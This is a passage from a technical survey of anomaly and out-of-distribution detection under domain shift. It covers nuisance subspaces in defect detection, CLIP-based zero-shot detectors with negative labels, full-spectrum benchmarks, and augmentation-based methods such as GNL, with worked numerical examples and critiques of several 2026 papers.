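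Mirzaei and colleagues object that environment labels are often unavailable. They instead alter images mildly, for example by changing the colours, while keeping each image's label, and they create artificial anomalies by distorting the regions that matter most to a pretrained network. Their method relies on an assumption about which changes are harmless instead of on environment labels.

Both causal models treat core and style as separate parts of an image, but an encoder may represent them in the same feature directions. If it does, a detector can't discard one without losing some of the other.

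### How far defects and nuisance overlap

Cao, Nghiem and colleagues measured this overlap in *NFAD*, published in August 2026. For each image patch, they computed the residual $r$ relative to either the nearest normal patch or a reconstruction by a network trained on normal images. Under a domain shift, they write the residual as

$$r = r_{\text{int}} + r_{\text{nui}},$$

where $r_{\text{int}}$ comes from the object itself, including any defect, and $r_{\text{nui}}$ comes from the imaging conditions.

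To find the directions of the second part, they altered normal training images and recorded how each patch's features moved. One set of alterations changed brightness, contrast, colour temperature and shading, and another replaced the background. For each set, they kept the 16 directions with the most movement. Together these 32 directions, made mutually perpendicular, form the columns of a matrix $V$ and span what the researchers call the nuisance subspace. The product $VV^\top r$ is the part of a residual inside that subspace, and its share of the squared length is

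$$f = \frac{\lVert VV^\top r\rVert^2}{\lVert r\rVert^2}.$$

For example, let $r = (3, 4)$ and let $V$ contain only the first axis. The part inside $V$ is $(3, 0)$, so $f = 9/25 = 0.36$. In DINOv3's 768-dimensional feature space, $f$ for a random 32-dimensional subspace would average $32/768$, or about 0.042.

Defective patches do not have a much lower $f$ than normal ones, as they would if defects and imaging conditions affected different directions. In the table below, the difference column applies the same formula to the average defect residual minus the average normal residual. WideResNet-50 is a convolutional network trained on labelled photographs.

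| Encoder and reference | Test images | $f$, defects | $f$, normal patches | $f$, difference | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, nearest patch | MVTec AD | 0.482 | 0.437 | 0.644 | 0.042 |
| DINOv2, nearest patch | MVTec AD | 0.389 | 0.336 | 0.657 | 0.042 |
| WideResNet-50, nearest patch | MVTec AD | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.365 | 0.048 |
| DINOv3, reconstruction | MVTec AD | 0.465 | 0.392 | 0.642 | 0.042 |
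| DINOv3, reconstruction | VisA | 0.365 | 0.315 | 0.485 | 0.042 |
| DINOv3, reconstruction | AeBAD-S | 0.420 | 0.421 | 0.581 | 0.042 |

The difference between the average defective patch and the average normal patch matters most for detection. Subtracting the averages cancels the nuisance that the two groups share, yet on DINOv3, 64% of the difference's squared length lies inside $V$. This share ranges from 33.5% for one type of circuit board to 82.1% for metal grids, far above chance for every product. Doubling $V$ to 64 dimensions doesn't separate the two groups either, as the DINOv3 shares become 64.7% for defective patches and 60.6% for normal ones.

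These results rule out a simple test that labels a patch by how much of its residual lies in $V$, since a patch with $f = 0.45$ could easily be either kind. They also show that a detector that removes $V$ loses some of the evidence of a defect.

The comparison with chance is weaker evidence than it looks. Encoder features vary much more in some directions than in others, so almost any difference between two patches lies largely in those directions, and $V$ probably contains many of them. In one experiment, replacing $V$ with the directions of greatest variation within images lowered the corrected detector's AUROC on AeBAD-S only from 91.0% to 90.5%. The similarity between defective and normal patches is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on the random baseline.

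Cao, Nghiem and colleagues conclude that direction cannot distinguish nuisance from defect at any patch. The measurement supports this for a detector without labelled defects. But $f$ reduces 32 directions to one number, so two residuals with the same $f$ can still point in different directions inside $V$. A classifier trained on examples of defects might separate them.

The length of the residual is still useful for detecting defects. Suppose a normal patch has the residual $(1.5, 2)$ and a defective one has $(3, 4)$. Both have $f = 0.36$, but the second is twice as long. New lighting adds 3 to the first coordinate of the normal patch, which becomes $(4.5, 2)$. Its length is now 4.92, almost the same as the defective patch's length of 5 under the old lighting. Removing the first coordinate leaves lengths of 2 and 4, which restores the original 1:2 ratio but discards 36% of the defect's squared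 length.

Location also helps distinguish lighting changes from defects, because a change in lighting usually affects large parts of an image while a defect affects a few patches. The NFAD correction relies on both size and location.

### Is DINOv2 sensitive to image corruption?

The results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on DINOv2. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, finds it almost insensitive to corruption, but in *NFAD*, DINOv2 gains more than any of the seven other encoders when the detector removes nuisance directions.

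Bhuyan enlarged CIFAR-10 images and summarised each as a single feature vector. He then trained diffusion models to estimate how probable a vector is, and flagged improbable ones. The AUROC for corrupted images measures how well these estimates separate them from clean ones, so a detector that should tolerate corruption would ideally have an AUROC of 50%, not 100%.

| Encoder | Corrupted images, diffusion score (%) | Corrupted images, nearest neighbours (%) | New classes, nearest neighbours (%) |
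|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90.7 | 92.1 | 91.1 |
| DINOv2 | 56.8 | 86.7 | 97.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 98.1 | 93.6 | 77.5 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the scoring rule. With the same DINOv2 features, replacing the diffusion score with the distance to the 50th-nearest neighbour raises the AUROC for corrupted images from 56.8% to 86.7%. The corruption moved the features but barely changed the diffusion score.

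A second measure in the study, the average fall in log-likelihood under blur and noise, also depends on how the features are processed. It is 81 for DINOv2 and 4,171 for ResNet-50 when the features are rescaled first. Without rescaling, it is 691 for ResNet-50.

The type of feature may also matter. DINOv2 is trained to give similar outputs for altered views of the same image, so its whole-image vector may discard information about brightness and noise. *NFAD* uses patch features from four intermediate layers, which may retain more of this information. This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither study compares the two types of feature on the same images.

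The tasks differ too. Recognising a corrupted CIFAR-10 picture requires the corruption to move the features noticeably. On AeBAD-S, the detector has to rank small defects above normal variation, and even a slight movement of the features can disrupt that ranking if the defect signal is weak.

The gain from removing nuisance is a poor measure of an encoder's sensitivity to the domain, because weaker encoders have more room to improve. On AeBAD-S, DINOv2 rose from 63.0% to 83.1%, while DINOv2 with registers rose from 85.1% to 91.2% and DINOv3 from 86.7% to 91.0%. Across all eight encoders, the correlation between the starting score and the gain is about −0.77. DINOv2's residuals have a smaller share in $V$ than DINOv3's, despite its larger gain.

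The two studies are therefore compatible. DINOv2's whole-image features respond less to corruption than those of the other two encoders, but still enough to cause false alarms under a nearest-neighbour score.

### Fog as a warning and as a false alarm

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in DINOv2's response to visual change. The researchers wanted to detect scenes that differ from a driving system's training data because of bad weather or unfamiliar objects. They fitted density models to whole-image features from several frozen encoders, mainly using Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. One encoder came from Grounding DINO, a system that finds objects described in text.

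The table gives FPR95, here the share of shifted images that each detector accepted. Every detector uses a normalising flow, a network that estimates how probable a feature vector is. For the real-weather results, the training data included clear-weather images from the same collection, so a new camera can't explain the differences.

| Encoder | Light synthetic fog (%) | Dense synthetic fog (%) | Real fog (%) | Night (%) | Rain (%) | Snow (%) |
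|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, RN50x64 | 67 | 21 | 4 | 23 | 22 | 3 |
| DINO, ViT-B/8 | 52 | 9 | 35 | 27 | 58 | 34 |
| DINOv2, ViT-G/14 | 83 | 54 | 46 | 31 | 58 | 28 |
| Grounding DINO, SwinB | 36 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 35 | 4 |

Grounding DINO flags every image with dense synthetic fog, which is an excellent result by the benchmark's standard. Full-spectrum evaluation counts these flags as false alarms because fog doesn't add a new class of object. DINOv2 accepts 83% of images with light fog, the most of the four models, which is the worst result by the benchmark's standard but the best if the goal is to tolerate fog.

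Flagging unfamiliar scenes can still help the driving system by identifying images it is more likely to mislabel. Keser and colleagues took a pixel-labelling network trained on Cityscapes and tested it on images of Indian streets. It scored 43.6% on a standard measure of overlap between predicted and true regions across all the images, and 49.4% on the quarter that the Grounding DINO monitor rated most familiar.

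The monitor's usual threshold would have been much less useful. In a separate test, the same monitor, set to accept 95% of the familiar images, accepted almost none of the Indian ones. An operator using that threshold would reject nearly all images from India, including many scenes that the network could partly handle.

### When training erases the signal

Training on one domain can cause the opposite problem, which *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) calls domain-sensitivity collapse. A classifier trained only on tissue slides has to distinguish types of tissue, but it never has to tell a slide from a satellite photograph. Features that would reveal that difference don't help with its task, so training can suppress them.

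In their linear example, each input is $x = ya + s$, where $y$ is a label of $+1$ or $-1$, $a$ is the direction that separates the classes, and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. The encoder computes $z = Ax$, and training penalises large weights. Weights that respond to directions perpendicular to $a$ increase the penalty without improving classification, so the best solution sets them to zero. A shift $\delta$ perpendicular to $a$ then gives $A\delta = 0$, so the features don't change however large the shift is, and no distance computed from them can detect it.

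For deep networks, the theory gives a bound instead of an exact result. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how much unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones within the class directions, and let $\tau^2$ be an upper bound on the average squared length of features outside those directions. The difference between the two groups' nearest-neighbour scores is then at most $\varepsilon + 4\tau^2$.

The proof mixes squared and ordinary distances. For ordinary distances, the same argument gives a term proportional to $\tau$, which is larger than $4\tau^2$ when $\tau$ is small. The theorem also assumes that unfamiliar images have little feature length outside the class directions. In the experiments with ordinary training, however, unfamiliar images had more feature length outside those directions than familiar images did in 38 of 40 data splits, so the signal is weakened but not always erased.

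The researchers tested the idea on eight image collections, each from a single domain. They measured effective rank, which estimates how many directions hold most of the variation in a set of features. For ResNet-50 trained on six types of colon tissue, the effective rank was 5.2 out of a possible 2,048. Six of the eight collections had an effective rank close to their number of classes. The other two, of rocks and rubbish, had much higher ranks because images within each class varied more.

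Their remedy, teacher-guided training, uses a frozen DINOv2 as a teacher. The method takes the teacher's features and removes the directions that separate the class averages. The new network learns both to classify and to predict what remains of those features. The teacher and the extra output layer are needed only during training, so detection takes no longer than before.

The results below use the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much the features normally vary in each direction. Their metric is FPR95, which here, as in *OpenOOD v1.5*, means the share of familiar images flagged, so lower is better.

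| Network | Images from other domains (%) | New classes in the same domain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.6 | 70.1 |
| ResNet-50, teacher-guided | 13.9 | 59.1 |
| DINOv2, ordinary fine-tuning | 22.3 | 68.3 |
| DINOv2, teacher-guided | 21.5 | 64.2 |
| DINOv2, frozen | 1.1 | 81.2 |

The DINOv2 rows are the clearest evidence of collapse because all three use the same model size and scoring rule. Fine-tuning on one domain increased the error on other domains' images from 1.1% to 22.3%. It also made new classes in the same domain somewhat easier to detect, although all the networks did badly on them.

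Teacher guidance nearly halved ResNet-50's error on other domains but barely helped DINOv2. Yang, Kar and colleagues suggest that a DINOv2 teacher adds little to a student that starts from the same weights. The gap between 22.3% and 1.1% doesn't fit this explanation well, because it shows that the student lost much of what the teacher retained. Another possible reason is that the student is trained to match the teacher only on images from the training domain, which may not preserve its response to other domains.

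The remedy also had uneven side effects. ResNet-50's classification accuracy rose by 7.7 points on rocks and fell by 4.1 points on yoga poses.

These results don't support using collapse to make a detector tolerate domain shift. The images from other domains showed different things, such as house numbers or chest X-rays, so even a tolerant detector should reject them. The study didn't include known classes under new conditions. In the linear example, a change in lighting disappears only if it is perpendicular to $a$. If a new stain makes healthy tissue look more like a tumour, it moves the features along $a$, the only direction that training has kept.

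## Zero-shot detection with image-text models under domain shift

Most of the detectors described so far learn what is normal from images, and those images carry the lighting and camera of the source domain. A detector built on an image-text model such as CLIP can work from a list of class names instead. The word "dog" doesn't belong to any camera or style, so in principle it covers a sketch of a dog as well as a photograph. The tests below check whether that works in practice. They show known classes as sketches, paintings or unusual photographs, all of which the detector should accept. (Class names alone don't help with one-class inspection, because a sound blade and a cracked one are both "blade".)

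### Why MCM rejects known classes in a new style

MCM scores an image by how far its best-matching class name stands out from the rest. *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models* (Sekeh and Wisell, 2026) also analyses a simpler cosine form, which uses the highest similarity as the score. A change of style affects the two forms differently. The example below has a thousand known classes and a temperature of 1.

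| Image | Cosine with best name | Cosine with each other name | MCM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.001105 |
| Sketch of a dog, every cosine 0.05 lower | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.001105 |
| Sketch of a dog, narrower gap | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.001051 |
| Photograph of an unknown object | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.001062 |

Under the cosine form, both sketches score below the unknown object, so any threshold that accepts the sketches also accepts the unknown object. The usual MCM score doesn't change when every similarity falls by the same amount, because the fall multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor. It drops only when the gap between the right name and the others narrows, as in the third row. A narrower gap is plausible for sketches because they lack colour and texture, which help distinguish dog breeds.

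### Negative labels

NegLabel, a method published in 2024, compares each image with negative labels as well as the known class names. It chooses these labels from WordNet, a large database of English words, by finding words far in meaning from every known class. An image that matches the known names better than the negative labels gets a high score.

Let $s(x,y)$ be the cosine similarity between image $x$ and the prompt for word $y$, and let $w(x,y) = e^{s(x,y)/0.01}$ be the weight of that word. A cosine higher by 0.02 makes the weight about seven times as large. With known names $y_1, \dots, y_K$ and the negative labels split at random into $B$ groups $G_1, \dots, G_B$, the score is

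$$S_{\text{Neg}}(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{\sum_{i} w(x,y_i)}{\sum_{i} w(x,y_i) + \sum_{n \in G_b} w(x,n)} .$$

NegLabel's numerator adds up the terms for all the known class names, whereas MCM's contains only the term for the best match. A drawing that fits "wolf" and "husky" equally well gets a low MCM score because neither name stands out, but it can still get a high NegLabel score because both names are known and count toward the numerator.

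The weakness lies in choosing the negative labels. Distance between text features is an imperfect guide to meaning, so some of the chosen words may describe known classes. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, a paper from May 2026, correct for these words without identifying them. They treat the word list as a mixture in which a share $\pi$ of the words relate to known classes and the rest are true negatives. Subtracting the expected contribution of the related words leaves an estimate of the average weight of a true negative:

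$$\hat N(x) = \frac{1}{1-\pi}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} w(x,u_j) - \frac{\pi}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} w(x,v_i)\right].$$

Here $u_1, \dots, u_m$ are words from the list. The $v_i$ stand for words related to the known classes, which the method imitates by adding a little random noise to the text features of the known names. The debiased score for one group of words is then

$$S_{\text{deb}}(x) = \frac{\sum_i w(x,y_i)}{\sum_i w(x,y_i) + m\,\hat N(x)} .$$

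For example, suppose the known classes are "dog" and "cat", and the word list contains "hound", "violin", "teapot" and "lighthouse". Only "hound" relates to a known class, so $\pi = 0.25$. The weights in the table omit a common factor that doesn't affect the scores, and the calculation ignores the small random noise.

| Image | dog | cat | hound | violin | teapot | lighthouse | NegLabel | Debiased |
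|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch of a dog | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Photograph of a lighthouse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

For the sketch, NegLabel gives $10/(10+8) = 0.56$, because "hound" counts against the dog. The average weight in the word list is 2 and the average weight of the known names is 5, so $\hat N = (2 - 0.25 \times 5)/0.75 = 1$, which is the true average of the three unrelated words. Using this estimate raises the score to $10/(10+4) = 0.71$. The lighthouse's score falls slightly, so the gap between the two images grows from 0.41 to 0.59.

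The correction is exact here only because the weight of "hound" equals the average for "dog" and "cat". If the words in the list fit an image much worse than the known names do, $\hat N$ can become negative and the score can exceed 1. Peng and colleagues set $\pi$ to 0.5 and report stable results over a wide range of values. They also prove that the estimation error shrinks as the word samples grow, but the proof assumes random samples, whereas the method picks 12,000 words from the densest regions of the text features. The bound is also very loose because dividing cosines by 0.01 introduces a factor of $e^{150}$, which no realistic number of words could offset.

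### Results on shifted ImageNet images

Peng and colleagues tested all three methods with the same CLIP model, ViT-B/16, and no training. The in-distribution images came from ordinary ImageNet or one of four variants:

- ImageNet-V2 has new photographs, collected by a procedure similar to the original one.
- ImageNet-Sketch has drawings.
- ImageNet-R has renditions such as paintings and cartoons.
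- ImageNet-A has unmodified photographs that its creators selected because a classifier got them wrong.

Every test used the same out-of-distribution images: plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and surfaces from Textures. Each cell below gives AUROC and then FPR95, in per cent, averaged over these four sets.

| In-distribution images | MCM | NegLabel | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
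| ImageNet | 90.8 / 43.9 | 94.2 / 25.4 | 94.5 / 22.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 87.4 / 55.6 | 93.1 / 29.8 | 93.5 / 26.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 82.3 / 70.1 | 93.6 / 27.4 | 93.9 / 26.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 76.7 / 76.7 | 94.5 / 20.6 | 94.8 / 18.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 72.2 / 80.9 | 87.9 / 43.2 | 89.1 / 38.7 |

MCM's AUROC fell by 8.5 points on sketches, 14 on renditions (ImageNet-R) and almost 19 on ImageNet-A. NegLabel's fell by less than one point on sketches and about six on ImageNet-A. NegLabel did slightly better on renditions than on ordinary photographs, but ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's thousand classes, which may have made that test easier.

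The pattern fits the explanation based on the gap between names. MCM's largest loss is on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs, so an unfamiliar medium can't explain it. But these photographs do confuse classifiers about which class they show, and that would hurt MCM more than NegLabel. This explanation remains an inference because Peng and colleagues report detection results but not the gaps.

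Debiasing adds much less than the negative labels do. It raised AUROC by 0.3 to 0.4 points on every set except ImageNet-A, where the gain was 1.2 points. The gain on sketches is the same as on ordinary ImageNet, so debiasing improves the detector in general more than it protects against a change of style.

In these tests, only the known classes changed style, so AUROC reflects any fall in their scores. In the worked example at the start, known and unknown images shifted together. FPR95 uses a threshold set on the shifted images, so it doesn't measure how many sketches a system would reject with a threshold set on ordinary photographs.

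Adaloglou and colleagues cite estimates that 59.5% of Places and 25.6% of Textures overlap with ImageNet's classes, so some images counted as errors were correctly accepted as in-distribution. The overlap is the same for all three methods, so the comparison between them is more reliable than their absolute scores.

NegLabel's performance also depends on its word list. With a list of common English words in place of WordNet, its average AUROC on ordinary ImageNet fell from 94.2% to 89.3%, below MCM's 90.8%. Most of the drop came from iNaturalist, where AUROC fell from 99.5% to 86.9%, while the results on scenes hardly changed. WordNet contains many plant names that a list of common words lacks. The method therefore works best when the list names what the unknown images show, which an operator can't check in advance. Debiasing recovered only about one point of the loss.

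### Full-spectrum scores

OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, includes a full-spectrum test that mixes ordinary and shifted images of known classes. The standard ImageNet test uses 45,000 validation images as in-distribution data. The full-spectrum test adds all of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2, plus 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Both tests use the same out-of-distribution images, so any difference in score comes from the added images.

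The benchmark divides unknown images into "near" and "far" groups by how hard they are to detect. The near group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images. The far group contains iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied set of photographs.

Zhang and colleagues' simplest baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability a classifier gives to its top class. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, MSP's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on the near group and from 85.2% to 72.3% on the far group. Most other detectors also lost more than 10 points on the near group.

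MSP did worse on the shifted images than the average suggests. When the unknown images stay the same, the AUROC of a mixed set is the average of the AUROCs of its parts, weighted by their size. The mixed set contains about 50,000 shifted images, including 30,000 from ImageNet-R and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2, and 45,000 ordinary ones. For the average to fall from 76.0% to 60.8%, the AUROC for the shifted images alone must be about 47%, so MSP ranked an image from a new class as more familiar than a shifted image from a known class slightly more than half the time.

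The classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.2% on ordinary images to 54.4% on the mixed set, so some of the images counted here as wrongly flagged may be ones it mislabelled.

More recent detectors haven't solved the problem. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, April 2026) introduced RAS, a detector that adjusts the activations in a classifier's second-to-last layer. It ranks them by size and replaces each with the average value at that rank on known images, which preserves their order. RAS then computes the energy score, which combines the classifier's raw scores for all classes. The table gives average AUROC over the five out-of-distribution sets, using the same ResNet-50.

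| Detector | Year | Standard (%) | Full-spectrum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 2017 | 81.5 | 67.7 |
| Energy | 2020 | 84.0 | 66.7 |
| ReAct, which caps large activations | 2021 | 87.2 | 73.6 |
| GradNorm, which uses the size of gradients | 2021 | 83.3 | 75.2 |
| RAS | 2026 | 86.6 | 70.3 |

RAS beats GradNorm by about three points on the standard test but trails it by five on the full-spectrum test. As with the industrial detectors, rankings on unshifted images poorly predict performance after a shift. On a smaller benchmark with 200 classes, where renditions make up more of the mixed set, RAS fell from 89.5% to 63.6%.

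These detectors all use a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues also tested zero-shot CLIP with two simple scores, including MSP, which they consider equivalent to MCM. CLIP did much better than a supervised network of the same size on the far group, both with and without shifted images, but results on the near group were mixed. They suggested that CLIP might need a detector designed for it, and NegLabel's results support this for the far group. Peng and colleagues used neither of the near sets, so their results don't show whether NegLabel can accept a painting of a known animal while rejecting a photograph of a closely related new one.

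### A theory of changing environments

Sekeh and Wisell's analysis, from October 2026, asks whether class names from an earlier environment can help a detector in the current one. Their environments bring different classes, and not simply a new style. For a test image, they compute MCM's softmax values for the current names and for the earlier names, and combine them class by class:

$$S(x) = \max_i \left[\, p_i^{\text{now}}(x) + A\, p_i^{\text{before}}(x) \right].$$

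The size of $A$ is the average cosine similarity between the two environments' images plus the average between their texts. If this sum exceeds a chosen threshold, the environments count as aligned and $A$ is positive. Otherwise, $A$ is negative.

The main theorem makes two assumptions about unknown images. First, an unknown image must match the earlier names overall at least as well as it matches the current ones, as measured by the sum in the softmax denominator. Second, its best match among the current names must exceed its average match with them by less than a fixed margin, and its best match among the earlier names must stay below a limit set by its best current match. Under these assumptions, the combined score accepts no more unknown images than ordinary MCM does at an adjusted threshold.

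Even if the theorem holds, it doesn't establish that the combined detector is better. Any detector can accept fewer unknown images by using a stricter threshold, so a fair comparison also needs the share of known images that each detector accepts, which the theorem omits. The published proof also has a gap because it replaces a sum of two exponentials with the exponential of a sum. This isn't valid in general; for example, $e^0 + e^0 = 2$, but $e^{0+0} = 1$. Sekeh and Wisell ran no experiments and did not check whether real images satisfy their assumptions.

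A separate result in the same paper doesn't depend on that proof and is more useful for domain shift. It concerns the cosine form of MCM. Let $\gamma$ be the average highest cosine for known images minus the average for unknown ones, and let $\nu$ be the sum of the two variances. If $\gamma$ is positive,

$$\text{AUROC} \ge \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2 + \nu} .$$

Suppose the averages differ by 0.05 and each group has a standard deviation of 0.02. The bound guarantees an AUROC of at least 76%, and if the scores follow bell curves, the actual value is 96%. Then suppose a change to sketches lowers the known images' average by 0.03 and leaves everything else the same. The guarantee falls to 33%, which is useless because random guessing gives 50%, and the bell-curve value falls to 76%. A shift can cause this drop by lowering the images' similarity to every class name if the score doesn't cancel the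 change.

Sekeh and Wisell's theorem on "hard" unknown images, whose average score is close to that of known images, does not prove their conclusion that no threshold can reliably reject these images while keeping the known ones. It shows only that the minimum acceptance rates for the two groups are close together. With an average of 0.30 for known images, an average of 0.28 for unknown images and a threshold of 0.20, the minimums are 12.5% and 10%. A detector that accepted 95% of known images and 10% of unknown images would satisfy both minimums and work well.

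They also consider a detector that keeps adding the names of each new environment to its list. Adding a name never lowers an image's highest cosine similarity, so at a fixed threshold the detector accepts at least as many unknown images as before. Negative labels have the opposite effect because each one adds to the denominator of the score.

### Changes over time

Naiknaware and Sekeh (2026), in *T-QPM*, deal with a fixed list of classes whose appearance changes gradually, as cars or phones do over several years. Their method, from March 2026, keeps CLIP frozen and updates its description of normal images at each time step. It requires a caption for every test image and combines four scores:

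- how well the image fits the best class name;
- how closely the image's pattern of probabilities over all the class names resembles the average pattern for a known class at that time;
- how well the caption fits the best class name;
- how closely the caption's pattern of probabilities resembles those same averages.

The method adds the two image scores and subtracts the two caption scores. Naiknaware and Sekeh reason that an unknown image may have a caption that overlaps with known classes even though the image looks different. But an accurate caption for a known image also fits a known class, so the subtraction lowers that image's score too. Subtracting the caption scores helps only if the captions of unknown images match the known classes more closely than those of known images do, or if the image scores make up the difference.

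At each time step, the method learns just two numbers, the weights of the second and fourth scores. Training also uses blurred or compressed copies of the images and penalises any difference between the scores of a copy and its original. The threshold stays fixed from the first step onwards, and a further penalty discourages sudden changes in the share of known images above it. T-QPM therefore addresses the problem of outdated thresholds, which MCM and NegLabel leave to the operator. But it needs labelled images from every time step, so it isn't a zero-shot detector.

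The published results are weak evidence that T-QPM works. The tables list ten T-QPM error rates for each of two CLIP models on Core50, a set of objects filmed in ten sessions with different backgrounds and lighting. Every rate for the second model equals the first model's rate multiplied by 1.10 at the early step or 1.12 at the late step, to two decimal places. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce this pattern.

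### Adapting CLIP to a task

Training CLIP on a list of classes adapts it to a task, which is different from adapting it to a domain. If the training images are all ordinary photographs, the model learns which distinctions between classes matter, but nothing about sketches or images from a new camera.

Pseudo-label probing, a method from Adaloglou and colleagues, is an example of task adaptation. CLIP labels each training image with the class name that fits it best, so nobody has to label the images by hand. A single linear layer then learns to predict these labels from the frozen image features. On five ImageNet tests in 2023, the method's average AUROC was higher than MCM's by 1.8 points with ViT-H and by 3.4 points with the larger ViT-G. With ViT-H, training only a linear layer also beat fine-tuning the whole encoder by an average of 7.3 points. Fine-tuning changes features that CLIP learned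 from a far more varied set of images, and Adaloglou and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning made CLIP worse at classifying shifted images.

By May 2026, task training no longer gave a clear advantage on ordinary ImageNet. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, NegPrompt, which learns its negative prompts, had the highest AUROC of the trained methods at 94.8%, with an FPR95 of 23.0%. Their own method scored 94.5% and 22.4% without training. They didn't test any trained methods on sketches and renditions, so their results don't show which approach handles a change of style better. There is some evidence that a linear layer can work under a shift. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a linear layer trained on frozen DINOv2 features beat a fully supervised network of the same size on both groups of unknown images, whether or not the known images included shifted ones.

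CLIP's size and varied training data didn't protect it against deliberately manipulated images. In the same 2023 study, Adaloglou and colleagues altered out-of-distribution images so that their features matched those of in-distribution ones, with changes too small for people to see. The AUROC of CLIP ViT-G, which has 1.8 billion parameters, fell from 86.2% to 50.3%, about the same as guessing.

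## Corrections that use no target images

A detector can't learn what a crack looks like from a list of class names, so for industrial inspection it has to learn from source images. Without target images, it also has to rely on an assumption about how new conditions will change a picture.

The simplest approach is to imitate the new conditions during training. *RoBiS* (2025), a detector for MVTec AD 2, simulates exposure changes on half of its training images. On cans, its pixel F1 was 1.9% under regular lighting and 0.8% under mixed lighting, while MSFlow's fell from 5.0% to 0.1%. All of these scores are too low to be useful. *RoBiS* was also designed with the knowledge that the test images included underexposure and overexposure, which an operator facing an unknown domain would not have.

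### Training on altered copies

GNL (generalised normality learning), which Cao and colleagues proposed with their 2023 benchmark, builds on RD4AD and trains the detector to treat an altered copy of an image like the original. For each normal image $x$, a program called AugMix blends random alterations to make two copies, $x'_1$ and $x'_2$. The researchers removed shears and sideways shifts from AugMix because these could make a normal object look anomalous.

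Write $b(x)$ for the output of RD4AD's bottleneck and $d(x)$ for the output of its decoder's last block. GNL adds two losses, with $N = 2$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[1 - \cos\big(b(x), b(x'_k)\big)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{lowf}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[1 - \cos\big(d(x), d(x'_k)\big)\right].$$

The total loss is $0.9\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ori}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{abs}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{lowf}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ori}}$ is RD4AD's reconstruction loss. A network could reduce the two new losses to zero by giving every image the same output, but it would then reconstruct the features badly, which would increase $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ori}}$.

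GNL also mixes each test image's features with those of a randomly chosen training image. In the encoder's first two blocks, it sorts both sets of feature values and combines them rank by rank. Suppose the test values are $(2, 9, 5)$ and the training values are $(3, 1, 2)$. With equal weights, the smallest test value, 2, becomes the average of 2 and 1, and the result is $(1.5, 6, 3.5)$. The largest value stays in the same place, but the range shrinks from 7 to 4.5. This step uses no target image except the one being scored. It relies on the assumption that an unusual spread of feature values comes from style, so it can also weaken the signal from a defect that produces extreme values.

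GNL raised AUROC on the coloured digits of MNIST-M from RD4AD's 58.1% to 70.9%, but scored two points lower than RD4AD on ordinary grey digits. Under strong contrast changes (levels 4 and 5) on MVTec AD, GNL still scored about 90%, while RD4AD lost about 30–35%. GNL did slightly worse than RD4AD under blur on both MVTec AD and CIFAR-10.

GNL can learn to ignore only the kinds of change in its augmented copies, and AugMix never replaces the background alone. When Mirzaei and colleagues recoloured the backgrounds of MVTec AD objects and added borders to its textures, GNL scored 54.0%, slightly below RD4AD's 56.8%.

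### Why standard methods did little

Domain generalisation, the study of models that work in unseen domains, has many methods for classifiers, but most need class labels or labels for several training domains. Carvalho and colleagues' method for anomaly detection also needs labelled environments. Such labels are usually of little use in one-class training, where every image has the same class and usually comes from one domain.

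Cao and colleagues therefore tested methods that need no labels, adding each to RD4AD. On coloured digits, all scored between 57.2% and 59.6%, about the same as RD4AD alone.

Two of these methods, MixStyle and a training-time version of feature matching, make new styles by blending the feature statistics of two training images. This works when the training set contains both photographs and paintings, but a single source domain has very little variety to blend. If all the training images are grey digits, for example, the blended images are grey digits too.

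AugMix doesn't have this limitation because it alters each image separately. But when used only as extra training data, it raised the score on coloured digits by just 1.5 points and lowered the score on PACS photographs from 81.5% to 76.4%. The researchers blame altered copies that look anomalous, which the detector learns to accept. GNL uses AugMix but leaves out the riskiest alterations and explicitly requires the copies to match the original.

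On PACS, each of GNL's two components helped more with a different style. The matching losses alone raised the score by 5.3 points on cartoons and 1.3 on art. Test-time feature matching alone raised it by 1.7 points on cartoons and 3.3 on art.

### Putting the style back

*Filter or Compensate* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) argues that GNL creates a new problem. GNL's decoder learns to leave out style, but the frozen encoder still records it. Suppose the encoder represents a part under new lighting as $(4, 3)$, where the second number is style, and the decoder outputs $(4, 0)$. The residual has length 3 even though the part has no defect.

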